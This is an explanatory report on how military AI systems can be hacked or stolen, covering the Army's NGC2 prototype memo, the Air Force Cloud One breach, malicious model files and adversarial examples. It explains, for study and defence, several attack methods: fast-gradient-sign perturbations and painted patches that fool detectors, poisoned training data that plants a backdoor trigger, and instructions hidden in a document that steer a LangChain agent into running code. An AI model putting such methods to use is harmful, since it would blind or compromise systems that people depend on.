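# Cyberattack and model theft as weaknesses of military AI systems

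## What military AI systems are made of, and the claim that they are easy to hack and steal

A military AI system is software that an armed force uses to interpret sensor data, draft documents, recommend actions or steer a machine. It relies on a model, which is a mathematical function whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Armed forces use such systems to search drone video for vehicles, plan supplies, write orders and guide weapons. An adversary can attack these systems with methods that work against any computer, such as stealing a password, and with some that work only against models. The adversary can also copy the model, because it is stored as a file of numbers. Analysts have argued since at least 2017 that AI therefore gives an enemy more to break into and more to steal.

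### From labelled pictures to a file on an aircraft

Searching drone video was one of the first jobs that the US military gave to AI. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (Hoadley and Sayler, 2020), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, cites a Pentagon source who counted more than 11,000 military drones, each recording more than three American football seasons' worth of high-definition footage a day. The Pentagon did not have enough people to watch it all. Project Maven, which began in 2017, used image-recognition software to pick out insurgent targets in Iraq and Syria.

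To build a detector that finds trucks in such video, a team starts with many thousands of frames from earlier flights, on which people have drawn a box around each vehicle and labeled its type. This training data also includes frames of empty road, so that the detector does not report a truck where there is none.

Then comes the training run. A program feeds a frame through a neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications and additions containing millions of adjustable numbers. These numbers start out random, and the first boxes land anywhere. The program measures the error with a quantity called the loss, *L*, which is large when the network's boxes miss the human ones. For each adjustable number *w* it works out how the loss would change if *w* rose a little, and then moves *w* a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

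*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step over all the frames many times. The detector learns what a truck looks like only from the labeled pictures, so someone who can alter the pictures or the labels can change the finished detector without touching its code. Planting material in the training data for this purpose is called data poisoning.

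When the detector does well on frames that the team held back from training, the team saves the numbers, which are called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights and the model's design (the order of its multiplications and additions) can run the model. The file is small compared with the effort that went into producing it. A detector with 25 million weights, at two bytes each, takes up 50 megabytes, roughly as much as a minute of high-definition video.

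A file of weights needs serving software to run it. The software loads the weights, resizes frames from the camera and performs inference, which means running the trained model on new input. Here the output is a list of boxes, each with a confidence score. The software also applies a threshold, for example by showing the operator only boxes that score above 0.6. An intruder who raised that threshold to 0.99 would hide most trucks from the operator without changing the weights.

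To put the detector on an aircraft, engineers usually store the weights at lower precision so that they fit a small computer, and then copy the file to every drone in the fleet. The detector depends on a camera, an operator who looks at the boxes, and often a radio link. If analysts later correct the detector's mistakes, the corrections become training data for the next version. Several organisations often own these parts. Hoadley and Sayler expected the armed forces to buy the algorithm separately and build it into a larger system, so the company holding the training data and the original weights may be a contractor with its own network and staff. The attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker can try to enter the system, mislead it or extract data from it, extends from the people who draw boxes on the training images to the operator's screen.

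### Where the models run

Military models run in different places partly because they differ in size, and where a model runs largely determines who can reach it. A model that detects trucks is small enough to run on a drone. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, is generally too big for that, since 100 billion weights at two bytes each take up 200 gigabytes and require a server with several specialised chips.

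On a cloud platform, the model sits in a data centre and users send it requests over a network. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial chatbots, works this way. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in written testimony to a House subcommittee on 14 May that it is on the network for "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive material below the level of secret (*On Science and Technology Posture*, 2026). In June he told an audience at the Hudson Institute that the department needs a separate cloud for secret and top secret work, one that is air-gapped, meaning cut off from other networks (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). An air gap keeps out intruders from the internet but does less to stop someone who already works inside.

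Commanders use command-and-control software to follow events and direct their forces. Its model may well run in a cloud too, but the output goes into a shared map or plan alongside many other feeds, and people act on the result without looking at the raw input. The Pentagon's main example is Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. The Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, whose members work alongside military units, builds tools on it and on GenAI.mil, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Michael said in June that specialists still draw up target lists "independent of AI", and that AI can help choose when to strike, based on the weather and the positions of American and allied forces. A false position in one of those feeds could therefore affect a strike even if no model had picked the target.

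Edge devices are hardware in the field, such as a drone's computer, that runs a model locally. Michael's testimony lists among the department's aims AI systems that work "at the tactical edge in degraded and denied environments", where an enemy jams or cuts the link to any data centre. The model then has to travel with the machine, and the enemy may capture both. Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing on 19 May, in remarks that The Cipher Brief printed, that the Pentagon was joining AI-driven targeting to autonomous munitions "at a pace that DoD directive 3000.09 was not designed to contemplate". The directive is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.

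Russia and China are also developing military AI. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2020 that Russia was putting most of its effort into uncrewed vehicles. Russia had reportedly built a combat module for ground vehicles that could identify targets by itself and might eventually engage them. Such a module would fully qualify as an edge device, but the evidence is press reporting about a prototype and does not show that Russian units received it. According to the same briefing, China was concentrating on autonomous vehicles and on making faster and better-informed decisions, which is the role of command-and-control software.

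### What an attacker may want

An attacker may be after secrets, wrong outputs or loss of service. The secrets include the weights and training pictures, which together reveal what a detector can and cannot recognise, and everything that users type into a chatbot or connect to it. Some secrets emerge only when a model combines its sources. Garrett Lee, who sells security products for Broadcom, described a hypothetical case at an industry conference covered by MeriTalk. An AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployments, each properly protected. If someone asks which units are likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days, the answer is an assessment of the force's weak points that no single document contained. Lee has a commercial interest in raising this concern, but the conditions for it exist. Officials at the event covered in MeriTalk's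 *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) said the Pentagon's data and AI office works across 800 data sources and reaches about 3 million users.

Wrong outputs are harder to notice than a theft or a breakdown. If the truck detector fails on trucks with a certain marking, the operator sees an empty road and has no reason to doubt it. Hoadley and Sayler also pointed out that people make mistakes one at a time, and usually different ones, whereas copies of an AI system can all fail at once and in the same way. Every drone running the detector with the same weights would miss the same trucks.

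The harm from losing access to an AI system depends on whether people can still do the work without it. According to Michael's testimony, the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used to need six to nine months to produce a corps-level operations order, a set of documents of more than 2,000 pages. With GenAI.mil, nine writers produced a complete one in six weeks. This was for an exercise, and the figures come from the official who runs the programme. But if a headquarters comes to plan on six weeks and nine writers, an outage at the wrong time would leave those writers unable to finish the order on time.

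An intruder's behaviour also depends on the aim. A spy reading a headquarters' prompts wants the platform to keep running without close scrutiny, while a saboteur does not care who notices once it is shut down.

### How far the Pentagon relied on AI in 2026

At the start of May 2026 the War Department (the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense) announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, which include suppliers of chips and data centres as well as model developers. The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, which handle secret data, and at Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) described as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

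Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is not on the list. Military Times reported that it had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restriction for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and it sued after the government labelled it a supply-chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the department was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers. The department was therefore already running classified work on a commercial model when it signed with the eight.

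Months after the department signed the agreements, basic questions about access were still open. In a memorandum of 27 October, Michael asked an advisory board to study how commercial providers should bring AI and cloud services onto classified networks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* lists his questions, which include what physical facilities the services require, how vendors would reach customer data on those networks, and whether one security approval could serve several parts of the department.

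The public user figures are for GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. In June, Michael said that AI users had grown from 80,000 in December to 1.5 million, out of a workforce of 3.5 million, and that they were "using AI every day". Fortune (2026) put the share at about 43% and added that nobody yet knew whether the work was any good.

There is some reason to doubt the "every day." Four weeks earlier, Michael testified that the chatbot had drawn 1.4 million unique users and 65 million prompts over five months. That is about 46 prompts per person, or two a week, although people who joined late pull the average down. The count of unique users also treats someone who tried the chatbot once the same as someone who uses it all day. The baseline of 80,000 doesn't show daily use either, since Military Times described it as the number of monthly users.

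A later figure is stronger because it covers a single week. An official quoted in September said the platform had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). At the start of that month, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the department had begun to add ChatGPT and Grok.

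Wide use does not mean dependence in combat. Michael said of GenAI.mil in June that "we're talking about the average employee" and not the troops of Central Command, and he gave job descriptions and reports to Congress as examples. He also said that every combatant command now had access to AI. The Pentagon was asking for close to $30 billion in fiscal 2027 for computing infrastructure to support more demanding uses. Staff had set up more than 100,000 agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps.

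### The claim that AI is easy to hack and steal

The argument that AI brings special security problems is older than any of these systems. Greg Allen and Taniel Chan made it in 2017 in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a Harvard study published by the Belfer Center. The study drew lessons for AI policy from four earlier fields: nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology. It predicted that the spread of AI would increase the number of "hackable things" and that adversaries would attack training data. It also warned that thieves could reproduce stolen AI tools at almost no cost.

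The Congressional Research Service took up much of this in its briefing of the same title, most recently updated in November 2020. It added that some of the new targets for hackers would be moving vehicles, so hacking them could kill people, and that the harm would be greatest where a whole class of systems had the same flaw. It went further than Allen and Chan on theft, calling AI systems "particularly vulnerable to theft by virtue of being almost entirely software-based".

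The argument compares stealing software with stealing the plans for an F-35 fighter. China might steal the plans, but would then need years to find the materials and develop the manufacturing processes. A thief who takes software can use it immediately and copy it at will. Allen and Chan made this comparison about the code of cyberweapons, which consist entirely of software, and the Congressional Research Service later applied it to AI systems in general.

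The briefing gives two reasons why the danger is even greater. First, much AI is dual-use, so a tool built for civilians can end up in a weapon. Second, researchers have shared their work fairly openly and put many such tools on public websites. Since anyone may download these public tools, this part of the argument is more about the spread of AI than about theft.

"Easy to hack" and "easy to steal" are separate claims, and one can be true of a system without the other. An enemy might fool the truck detector with a coat of paint and never see its weights, or copy the weights from a contractor's server without disrupting any drones. The theft claim has three parts: that a thief can get the file, that the file is enough to run the system, and that running it gives the thief something of military value. The F-35 comparison is relevant only to the last two parts, not to how hard it is to get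 the file.

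## How AI adds entry points to defence networks

The truck detector needs video from the aircraft, storage for its training pictures, servers to train on and a channel for sending new versions to the fleet. An intruder can attack any of these without knowing how a neural network works. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) argues that such break-ins are often more practical than the mathematical attacks on models common in the academic literature, provided the attacker can get into the network. Smith and Ingram work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory.

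### What an AI project connects to the network

An AI project usually begins by pooling data. The US Army is replacing separate command systems for jobs such as artillery and supply with Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), whose applications share their data. In the U.S. Army press release *Army leaders* (2026), officials say this will speed up commanders' decisions and let every level of the force run AI programs. An intruder who broke into an old supply system could read supply data, but with pooled data one stolen login may also expose the artillery's targets, unless the system checks each user's clearance and job before releasing anything. The system should also log who read what, so that investigators can trace a theft.

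Pooling data often means joining networks that administrators used to keep apart. Anduril, which built the NGC2 prototype, said its software would unify data across secure and unclassified networks (Taylor, 2025, *Next Generation Command and Control prototype to be developed for U.S. Army*). An intruder can then start from the weakest machine on one side and work towards the other. The usual defence is a filter at the junction that passes only the kinds of message the two sides need. In its own cloud, the Air Force replaced a few checkpoints, which had become bottlenecks, with software that checks each user's identity and device before granting access, according to Federal News Network's *DoD Cloud Exchange Keynote* (2021).

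Training a large model takes more computing power than most headquarters own, so a project rents servers from a cloud provider. Someone then needs an administrator's account for the control plane, the part of the platform used to start and stop those servers and decide who may log in. A thief with such an account may be able to copy an entire disk without breaking into any of the programs that use it. Defenders try to keep these accounts few, require a second proof of identity besides the password, and grant administrator rights for hours at a time instead of permanently.

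Outside companies supply many of the applications. NGC2 combines more than 40 from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). An intruder who exploits a flaw in one application can read or change whatever that application is allowed to. Testers can examine the code before the Army admits it. Administrators can then run the application in a closed compartment that holds only the data it needs, to reduce the damage from any flaw the testers missed.

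These permissions matter more with language models, because staff connect the models to other software. An agent linked to a database can run commands on it, and an agent with access to a terminal can run programs. Smith and Ingram cite a flaw disclosed in 2023 in LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to data and other programs. One component, meant for mathematics, ran the model's output as code. An attacker who could steer that output, for instance with instructions hidden in a document, could therefore run programs on the machine. The usual safeguard is to give an agent only the rights its task requires. This is a large job at the Pentagon because its staff have set up so many agents.

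Software updates are another entry point. Zach Kramer, who heads Anduril's mission command office, described the NGC2 cycle in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* as three weeks of development, a field trial, and then changes based on the soldiers' comments. Frequent updates fix vulnerabilities quickly, but an intruder who controls the servers that assemble an update can get the Army to install malicious code. Smith and Ingram report that mistakes in the automated release process of TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, would have let an attacker distribute malicious code in the same way. Developers can protect the build servers and sign each release cryptographically, and machines in the field can refuse any release without a valid signature.

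Storing a model's weights at lower precision so that it can run on a small computer adds another step that ordinary software does not have. Researchers have built models that behave normally at full precision but misbehave after this conversion. Testing only the original would miss the misbehaviour, so the tests have to cover the version installed on the aircraft.

### Why opening a model file can run a program

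Very few projects train a model from scratch. A team building a truck detector would probably download a general image-recognition model from a public site and train it further on drone video. The downloaded weights are harmless by themselves, but the file may also contain harmful code.

Many developers save models with pickle, a standard part of the Python programming language. Pickle can store almost any Python object by writing a list of instructions for rebuilding it, which the computer follows when someone loads the file. Some of these instructions can call other functions on the computer, and by default pickle does not restrict which functions they call. A malicious file can therefore start a program as soon as someone loads it. The program has all the rights of the person who loaded the file, which on a training server may include access to the training pictures and the finished weights.

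Keras, a library for building neural networks, had a similar problem for a different reason. It lets developers write their own small operations, called Lambda layers, and saves them as code inside the model file. Its developers added a "safe mode" after version 2.12. However, Keras still has to open older models, so it uses the old, vulnerable method for files from earlier versions. An attacker can exploit this by supplying a file in the old format. Smith and Ingram point out that an organisation with fully updated software may therefore still be exposed.

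Criminals and pranksters have already used these weaknesses. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models that exploited pickle on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The site added defences, but a year later researchers were still finding malicious models that used the same weakness. The site hosted hundreds of thousands of models, so a random download was very unlikely to be one of the malicious ones. Those odds are less reassuring for an armed force, because an enemy would choose a model that the force's engineers were likely to want. The count also leaves out any malicious models that nobody detected.

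Libraries carry the same risk. In late 2022 an attacker uploaded a package named "torchtriton" to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers download software. A genuine component of the test versions of PyTorch, another machine-learning library, had the same name. PyTorch kept that component in its own index, but the installation program installed the PyPI version by default, so the attacker could reach people who asked for the real package without breaking into PyTorch. The attacker's package collected usernames, network addresses, system settings and files from the user's home folder and sent them out.

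Smith and Ingram's examples come from civilian software, and they report no case of a malicious model entering a military network this way. Still, the Pentagon uses the same kinds of tools, and an air gap does not stop a malicious file that staff carry across it. Smith and Ingram recommend ordinary precautions. A team should check the file's digital signature, which shows that nobody has changed it since the publisher signed it, and turn on the library's safe loading. It should also scan the file and open it on an isolated machine before using it on any important system. Smith and Ingram call the alternatives to pickle limited, although one format, safetensors, stores a model's numbers and their labels without any code to run.

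A model that an armed force downloads can have a valid signature and no malicious code, yet still contain hidden behaviour that someone trained into its weights. *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), by a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, explains why such behaviour is hard to find. An auditor can read ordinary code and follow what it does, but a neural network's behaviour can depend on billions of numbers set in training. Reading the code that multiplies those numbers tells the auditor little about whether the model is safe.

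### The Army's memo on its command-and-control prototype

NGC2 had most of these features in its first months: pooled data, outside applications and a fast schedule. The Army awarded Anduril $99.6 million in July 2025 to build a prototype with partners that included Microsoft and the data-analysis company Palantir. On 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, a chief technology officer in the Army's information office who had to authorise the prototype, signed a memo on its security that Breaking Defense obtained. Pomerleau reported in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

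His main finding was that any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, whatever the user's clearance or job. A soldier who needed only supply reports could open unrelated classified material, and so could an intruder using that soldier's login. This cancels much of the benefit of clearances, because an enemy can target the least careful user on the system.

The prototype also kept no log of what users did. "We cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, according to *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk,’ U.S. army memo*, a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. Without logs, the Army could not have shown whether anyone had misused the data. The two faults are worse together because, if everyone can read everything, a log is the only remaining way to catch a spy who has a valid password.

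Chiulli's last findings concerned third-party code. The platform hosted applications that had not gone through the Army's security assessment. One contained 25 high-severity vulnerabilities. Three others, still under review, each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that needed assessment. These larger counts may overstate the danger, because reviewers often find that an attacker could not reach a flaw or gain anything from it. But nobody had yet assessed these flaws, and the three applications were already on the platform. Chiulli concluded that an adversary could probably gain lasting access without detection and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk".

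Anduril called the findings "an outdated snapshot" and said it had dealt with them in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, but Chiulli's complaint covered the whole prototype and the applications on it. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of the process of finding and fixing flaws. He later told Reuters, in an interview carried by The Sunday Guardian, that the Army had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

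Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, accused whoever leaked the memo of bad faith, but he also gave the most informative answer to it. He said that the initial prototype had not included all the features of Lattice, the company's core software, and that Anduril had since "turned on all of the features that Lattice already had". This makes the quick repair believable, but by his account the protections were off in a prototype that the Army was about to take into the field. On 16 September, eleven days after Chiulli signed the memo, soldiers at Fort Carson in Colorado were firing howitzers in the system's first exercise.

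Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected to the memo itself. He told Washington Technology that officials should have brought the right people into a room, and that "writing a memo is not how we're going to do business". A conversation may well have been faster, but a written finding lets someone check a year later whether the fault is gone. The public evidence that the Army repaired these faults consists of statements by the Army and its contractors.

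The programme has grown quickly since then. In May 2026 the 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 in an exercise that included cyber and electronic attacks modelled on real threats, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, but the Army did not say how well the system withstood them. In June the Army chose Anduril over Lockheed Martin to lead the shared data layer. About 10,000 soldiers tested the system in the Mojave Desert in July. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reported that they liked the live map of their own units and some of the AI applications, but that hardware overheated, connections dropped, and some applications did not show all the data they needed. These faults are little evidence of how secure the system is, because an intruder could read all the data on a platform that works perfectly.

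III Armored Corps in Texas began to receive the basic parts of NGC2 in September. In October the Army awarded Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, beginning with the Pacific-focused I Corps, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026). More than 60 companies now contribute, and the Army intends to keep adding and dropping vendors, so reviewing third-party code will be a permanent job. That work was behind schedule in 2025 on a much smaller system. Army leaders told Axios that cybersecurity had shaped the platform. In GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*, Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, who is in charge of the Army's networks, called data security critical to deploying it.

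### The breach of Cloud One

Chiulli warned only of what an intruder could do, but somebody did break into Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform. Reuters broke the story on 27 November 2026, and Global News carried it under the headline *U.S. Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform targeted in hack*. The platform dates from 2017 and combines the services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. At the end of 2020 it held 60 systems and nearly 4,000 terabytes of data. It now runs scores of applications, including one that collates air-defence radar data from across North America and another that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations.

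One of Reuters' sources said the hackers used a software vulnerability to reach the control plane, which the source compared to a universal remote. The control plane manages the servers that run both the radar and munitions applications, so an intruder there does not have to break into each application separately. In theory, the intruders could have checked which aircraft were fit to fly or tracked shipments of spare parts. Reuters could not establish whether they did, who they were or whether they took any data.

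The known disruption came after the intrusion was discovered, when the Air Force paused the move of back-office applications to Cloud One and some users lost their administrator rights. Updates to applications already on the platform stopped, just as companies across the industry were disclosing a new batch of serious vulnerabilities. The response to one intrusion therefore left Air Force staff temporarily unable to fix other vulnerabilities. A force that depends on a single platform for its AI tools could face the same choice between keeping an intruder out and updating its software.

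Two anonymous sources disagreed about how serious the breach was. One told Reuters, "A breach here is a big deal." The other, a person familiar with the incident, told the Associated Press (2026) that it was a minor nuisance which had not affected any classified or mission-critical system, and that the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command had dealt with the threat. IBTimes UK's *US Air Force's Cloud One Reportedly Hacked Three Years After Leaders Boasted* reported that the Air Force would not discuss the matter and that a Pentagon official said only that the department's systems were "safe, secure".

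The Associated Press's source described the harm the hackers had done, while Reuters' sources largely described what the hackers could have reached. Both accounts can be right if the hackers got into the control plane and did little with it. But "minor nuisance" fits badly with other reported details. The Associated Press itself reported that the White House's National Security Council was involved in the investigation, and a source told Reuters that investigators had called in Cyber Command to assess the damage. The timing fits even less well. The Associated Press's source dated the intrusion to early 2026, and Reuters' sources said that staff discovered it in about the past month, during an upgrade. If both are correct, the hackers went unnoticed for more than half a year.

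In DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026), Taylar Rajic of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, rejected the reassurance, arguing that personnel and logistics records are useful to an adversary even if nobody classifies them as critical. Her point is strong, because the location of spare parts can show which aircraft a force expects to fly. Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, said the service had been unable even to track the incident properly. He left in 2021 and has criticised the service since, so his comment is weaker evidence about what happened inside Cloud One this year.

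It is unclear which contractor was running the platform when the hackers got in. Reuters reported that Leidos took over from SAIC in 2025, but a Leidos spokesperson told DefenseScoop that it did so in May, under a contract worth $454.9 million. If the spokesperson's date is right, Leidos took over while the hackers were already inside, and they may have kept their access after the handover. Rajic wants the Pentagon to hold such vendors more responsible for the data they protect.

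Three years earlier, Cloud One's leaders had claimed a "100% success rate" against roughly 10 million attempted intrusions a year. That rate can include only the attempts that defenders notice, so an undetected break-in would not lower it.

This was a breach of a cloud platform, not of an AI system, and nobody has reported the theft of a model. Rajic and Chaillan both thought the hackers had probably not needed AI. The breach matters for military AI because models run on such platforms. By 2021, for example, the Pentagon's former AI centre had moved its development work to Platform One, a set of programming tools hosted on Cloud One. If a platform stores model weights, an intruder in its control plane may be able to copy them, or change the software that serves them, without attacking the model itself.

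### Weaknesses older than AI

Missing access controls and an unpatched control plane resemble the flaws that weapons testers found a decade ago. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that nearly every major weapon system tested during its development between 2012 and 2017 had serious vulnerabilities. Two testers needed an hour to get into one system and a day to take full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. In one programme, the developers had fixed only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment. Some officials dismissed the test results as unrealistic.

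The Army had also found that its new communications network was vulnerable to hackers (Pressman, 2016, *U.S. Army Finds Its New Communications Network Is Vulnerable to Hackers*). Contractors have little reason to build protections that their contracts do not mention. When the GAO reviewed weapons cybersecurity again in 2021, it found that the Pentagon had improved its testing and guidance, but that some weapons contracts still set no cybersecurity requirements or gave no way to verify them.

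Most of the weaknesses at NGC2 and Cloud One could therefore have existed without AI. Chiulli would have had the same complaints about a shared database with no AI models on it. The National Academies committee made no special recommendations on how to use AI in defence software, partly because the technology was changing too fast, and partly because it believed its general advice would still apply. That advice includes writing programs in languages that prevent common memory errors, and replacing documents that people check by hand with evidence that software can verify.

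AI makes the problem larger. It gives armed forces a reason to pool data that they used to keep apart, so an old fault such as a weak password exposes more. It also brings in files whose behaviour nobody can check by reading them, and it writes some of the new code. The committee cites a study by Pearce and colleagues in which about 40% of the code from GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, had well-known kinds of security flaw. In a 2023 study by Perry and colleagues, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one. The assistants in these studies are now years out of date, so their figures are a poor guide to current tools. There is still reason for concern, because models learn from human-written code that nobody vetted, and programmers now produce far more code than reviewers can read closely.

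### The argument that moving slowly is the greater risk

The Army's leaders know about these dangers and are going ahead. Dan Driscoll, the secretary of the Army, said in July 2026 that the biggest risk to national defence was "not moving fast enough". He thinks the side that finds a target, processes the data and strikes first will win. An army that spends three years perfecting its software may lose to one that fielded a flawed version in the first year.

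The GAO's findings support this argument, because if the old systems had many vulnerabilities, keeping them in service while the Army perfects a replacement is not safe either. Frequent updates also allow faster repairs. Garciga spoke of fixing many flaws in days or weeks, whereas the weapons programme in the GAO's study had left 19 of 20 unfixed between assessments.

There is less evidence for the military benefit. The Army says that NGC2 lets soldiers attack more targets in less time, but its July announcement included no measurements. Anduril wrote that crews using its software at Fort Carson fired "digitally in seconds" while crews with the older system struggled with delays, but the company was describing its own product. Soldiers who told DefenseScoop that the live tracking was useful are a better source, although they were describing its convenience in an exercise, not whether it would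 help win a war.

A commander sees at once that a plan is late, but may never learn that the enemy has read it. A hidden intruder can even turn the speed of a shared system against its owner, because a fast and accurate picture of every friendly unit would be very valuable to the enemy.

Much of the disagreement is about how much time security takes, which varies from one control to another. According to Luckey, Lattice already had the features that the prototype lacked, so switching them on before the first exercise should have taken little time. Reviewing hundreds of possible flaws in outside applications takes longer, and there security does come at the expense of speed. The Air Force has tried to reduce this trade-off by replacing long, one-off security approvals with continuous ones. The National Academies committee similarly favours automatic checks.

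Chaillan complains that the Air Force moved too slowly on defence because it did not keep up with the continuous monitoring and AI tools he wanted for protecting Cloud One. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that the military should concentrate on surviving breaches and recovering quickly, but that nobody can recover from an attack they have not noticed. Quick repair is the best argument for fielding unfinished software, but it also depends on noticing the attack. The Army can keep its three-week cycle and still refuse to field any version that does not record who is using it.

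## Attacks through training data and inputs

An attacker can change what a model does without logging in to the system. They can do this by painting a vehicle, editing a public web page or sending an email, because the model later takes in the picture, page or message as ordinary data. Good passwords and patched servers do not stop such attacks, and a log of who used the system is little help against them.

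### How a small change misleads a detector

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model produce a wrong output. The attacker keeps the model's weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss, the measure of error that training adjusts the weights to lower.

Let *x* be the pixel values in a picture of a truck, *y* the correct answer and *δ* the list of changes, one for each pixel. The attacker wants to

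maximise *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*), with every |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε*

The limit *ε* keeps each change too small for a person to notice. For changes this small, the loss is close to a straight-line function of the pixels:

*L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*) ≈ *L*(*x*, *y*) + Σ *δᵢgᵢ*

Here *gᵢ* is ∂*L*/∂*xᵢ*, the rate at which the loss rises as pixel *i* gets brighter. Each term in the sum involves only one pixel, so the attacker can treat the pixels separately. Where *gᵢ* is positive, the best move is to brighten the pixel by the full *ε*, and where it is negative, to darken it by the full *ε*. That gives the whole solution in one step:

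*δ* = *ε* × sign(∇ₓ*L*)

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method. Using it to alter one picture takes about as much computing as one training step on that picture.

Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a detector's score. Suppose a detector's truck score is a weighted sum of 1,000 pixels, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the attacker can change each one by at most *ε* = 0.05. If the attacker moves every pixel by this amount against the sign of its weight, the score falls by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5. A truck that scored 0.9 now scores 0.4, so an operator whose software shows only boxes above 0.6 no longer sees the truck's box.

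Random noise of the same strength has little effect because its increases and decreases mostly cancel out. It typically shifts the score by √1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.016, which is roughly 30 times less than the deliberate change does. A detector can therefore work despite dust and a dirty lens and still fail when an attacker chooses the change. The gap widens as pictures get larger, because the deliberate shift grows with the number of pixels and the random shift grows only with the square root of that number.

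Real networks are not linear, so the straight-line approximation holds only over a short distance. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. This requires white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's weights. An attacker with black-box access, who can only send inputs and see outputs, can estimate the gradient from many queries or compute it on a copy of the model, since a picture that fools one model often fools a similar one.

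### From pixels to painted vehicles

An enemy normally can't edit the pixels inside a drone's camera, so it has to change the truck or its surroundings, usually with a printed patch or a painted pattern. The patch can be as bright as the printer allows, so the limit *ε* no longer applies, but the patch covers only part of the picture. Because it also has to work from different heights and angles and in different light, its designers simulate many such views, *t*, and maximise the average loss over them, E[*L*(*t*(*x* + *δ*), *y*)].

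In the most famous physical test, reported in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier misread it in every picture taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. But they had trained the classifier themselves and had its weights, and it was not driving the car. DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, overstated the experiment when it said a self-driving car's software had read the altered sign as a 45 mph speed limit. The classifier also had an easier task than a drone's detector, because it only had to name a sign, while the detector has to find a truck somewhere in a landscape.

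Du, Chen and colleagues tested an attack closer to the military case in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022). They printed patches, placed them on or near real cars and photographed the cars from above. The patches made the detector considerably worse at finding the cars. Changes in light and weather, and the distance between camera and target, make such a patch harder to use against a camera at a great height.

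All these researchers had advantages that an enemy might lack. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could look inside the model. The 84.8% figure comes from a well-informed attack on a known classifier at short range, so it is a poor guide to how often a patch would hide a truck from an unfamiliar detector several kilometres overhead. An update to the detector might also make the patch useless.

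### Poisoned training data

An attacker can tamper with a detector during training instead of fooling it afterwards. For example, the attacker might add pictures of trucks with a particular marking to the training data and label them as empty road. The detector would then learn to ignore trucks with that marking. It would still find other trucks just as well, and it would pass its tests because the test pictures don't contain the marking. The attacker could then hide real trucks from the detector by painting the marking on them. Hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger, such as this marking, is called a backdoor.

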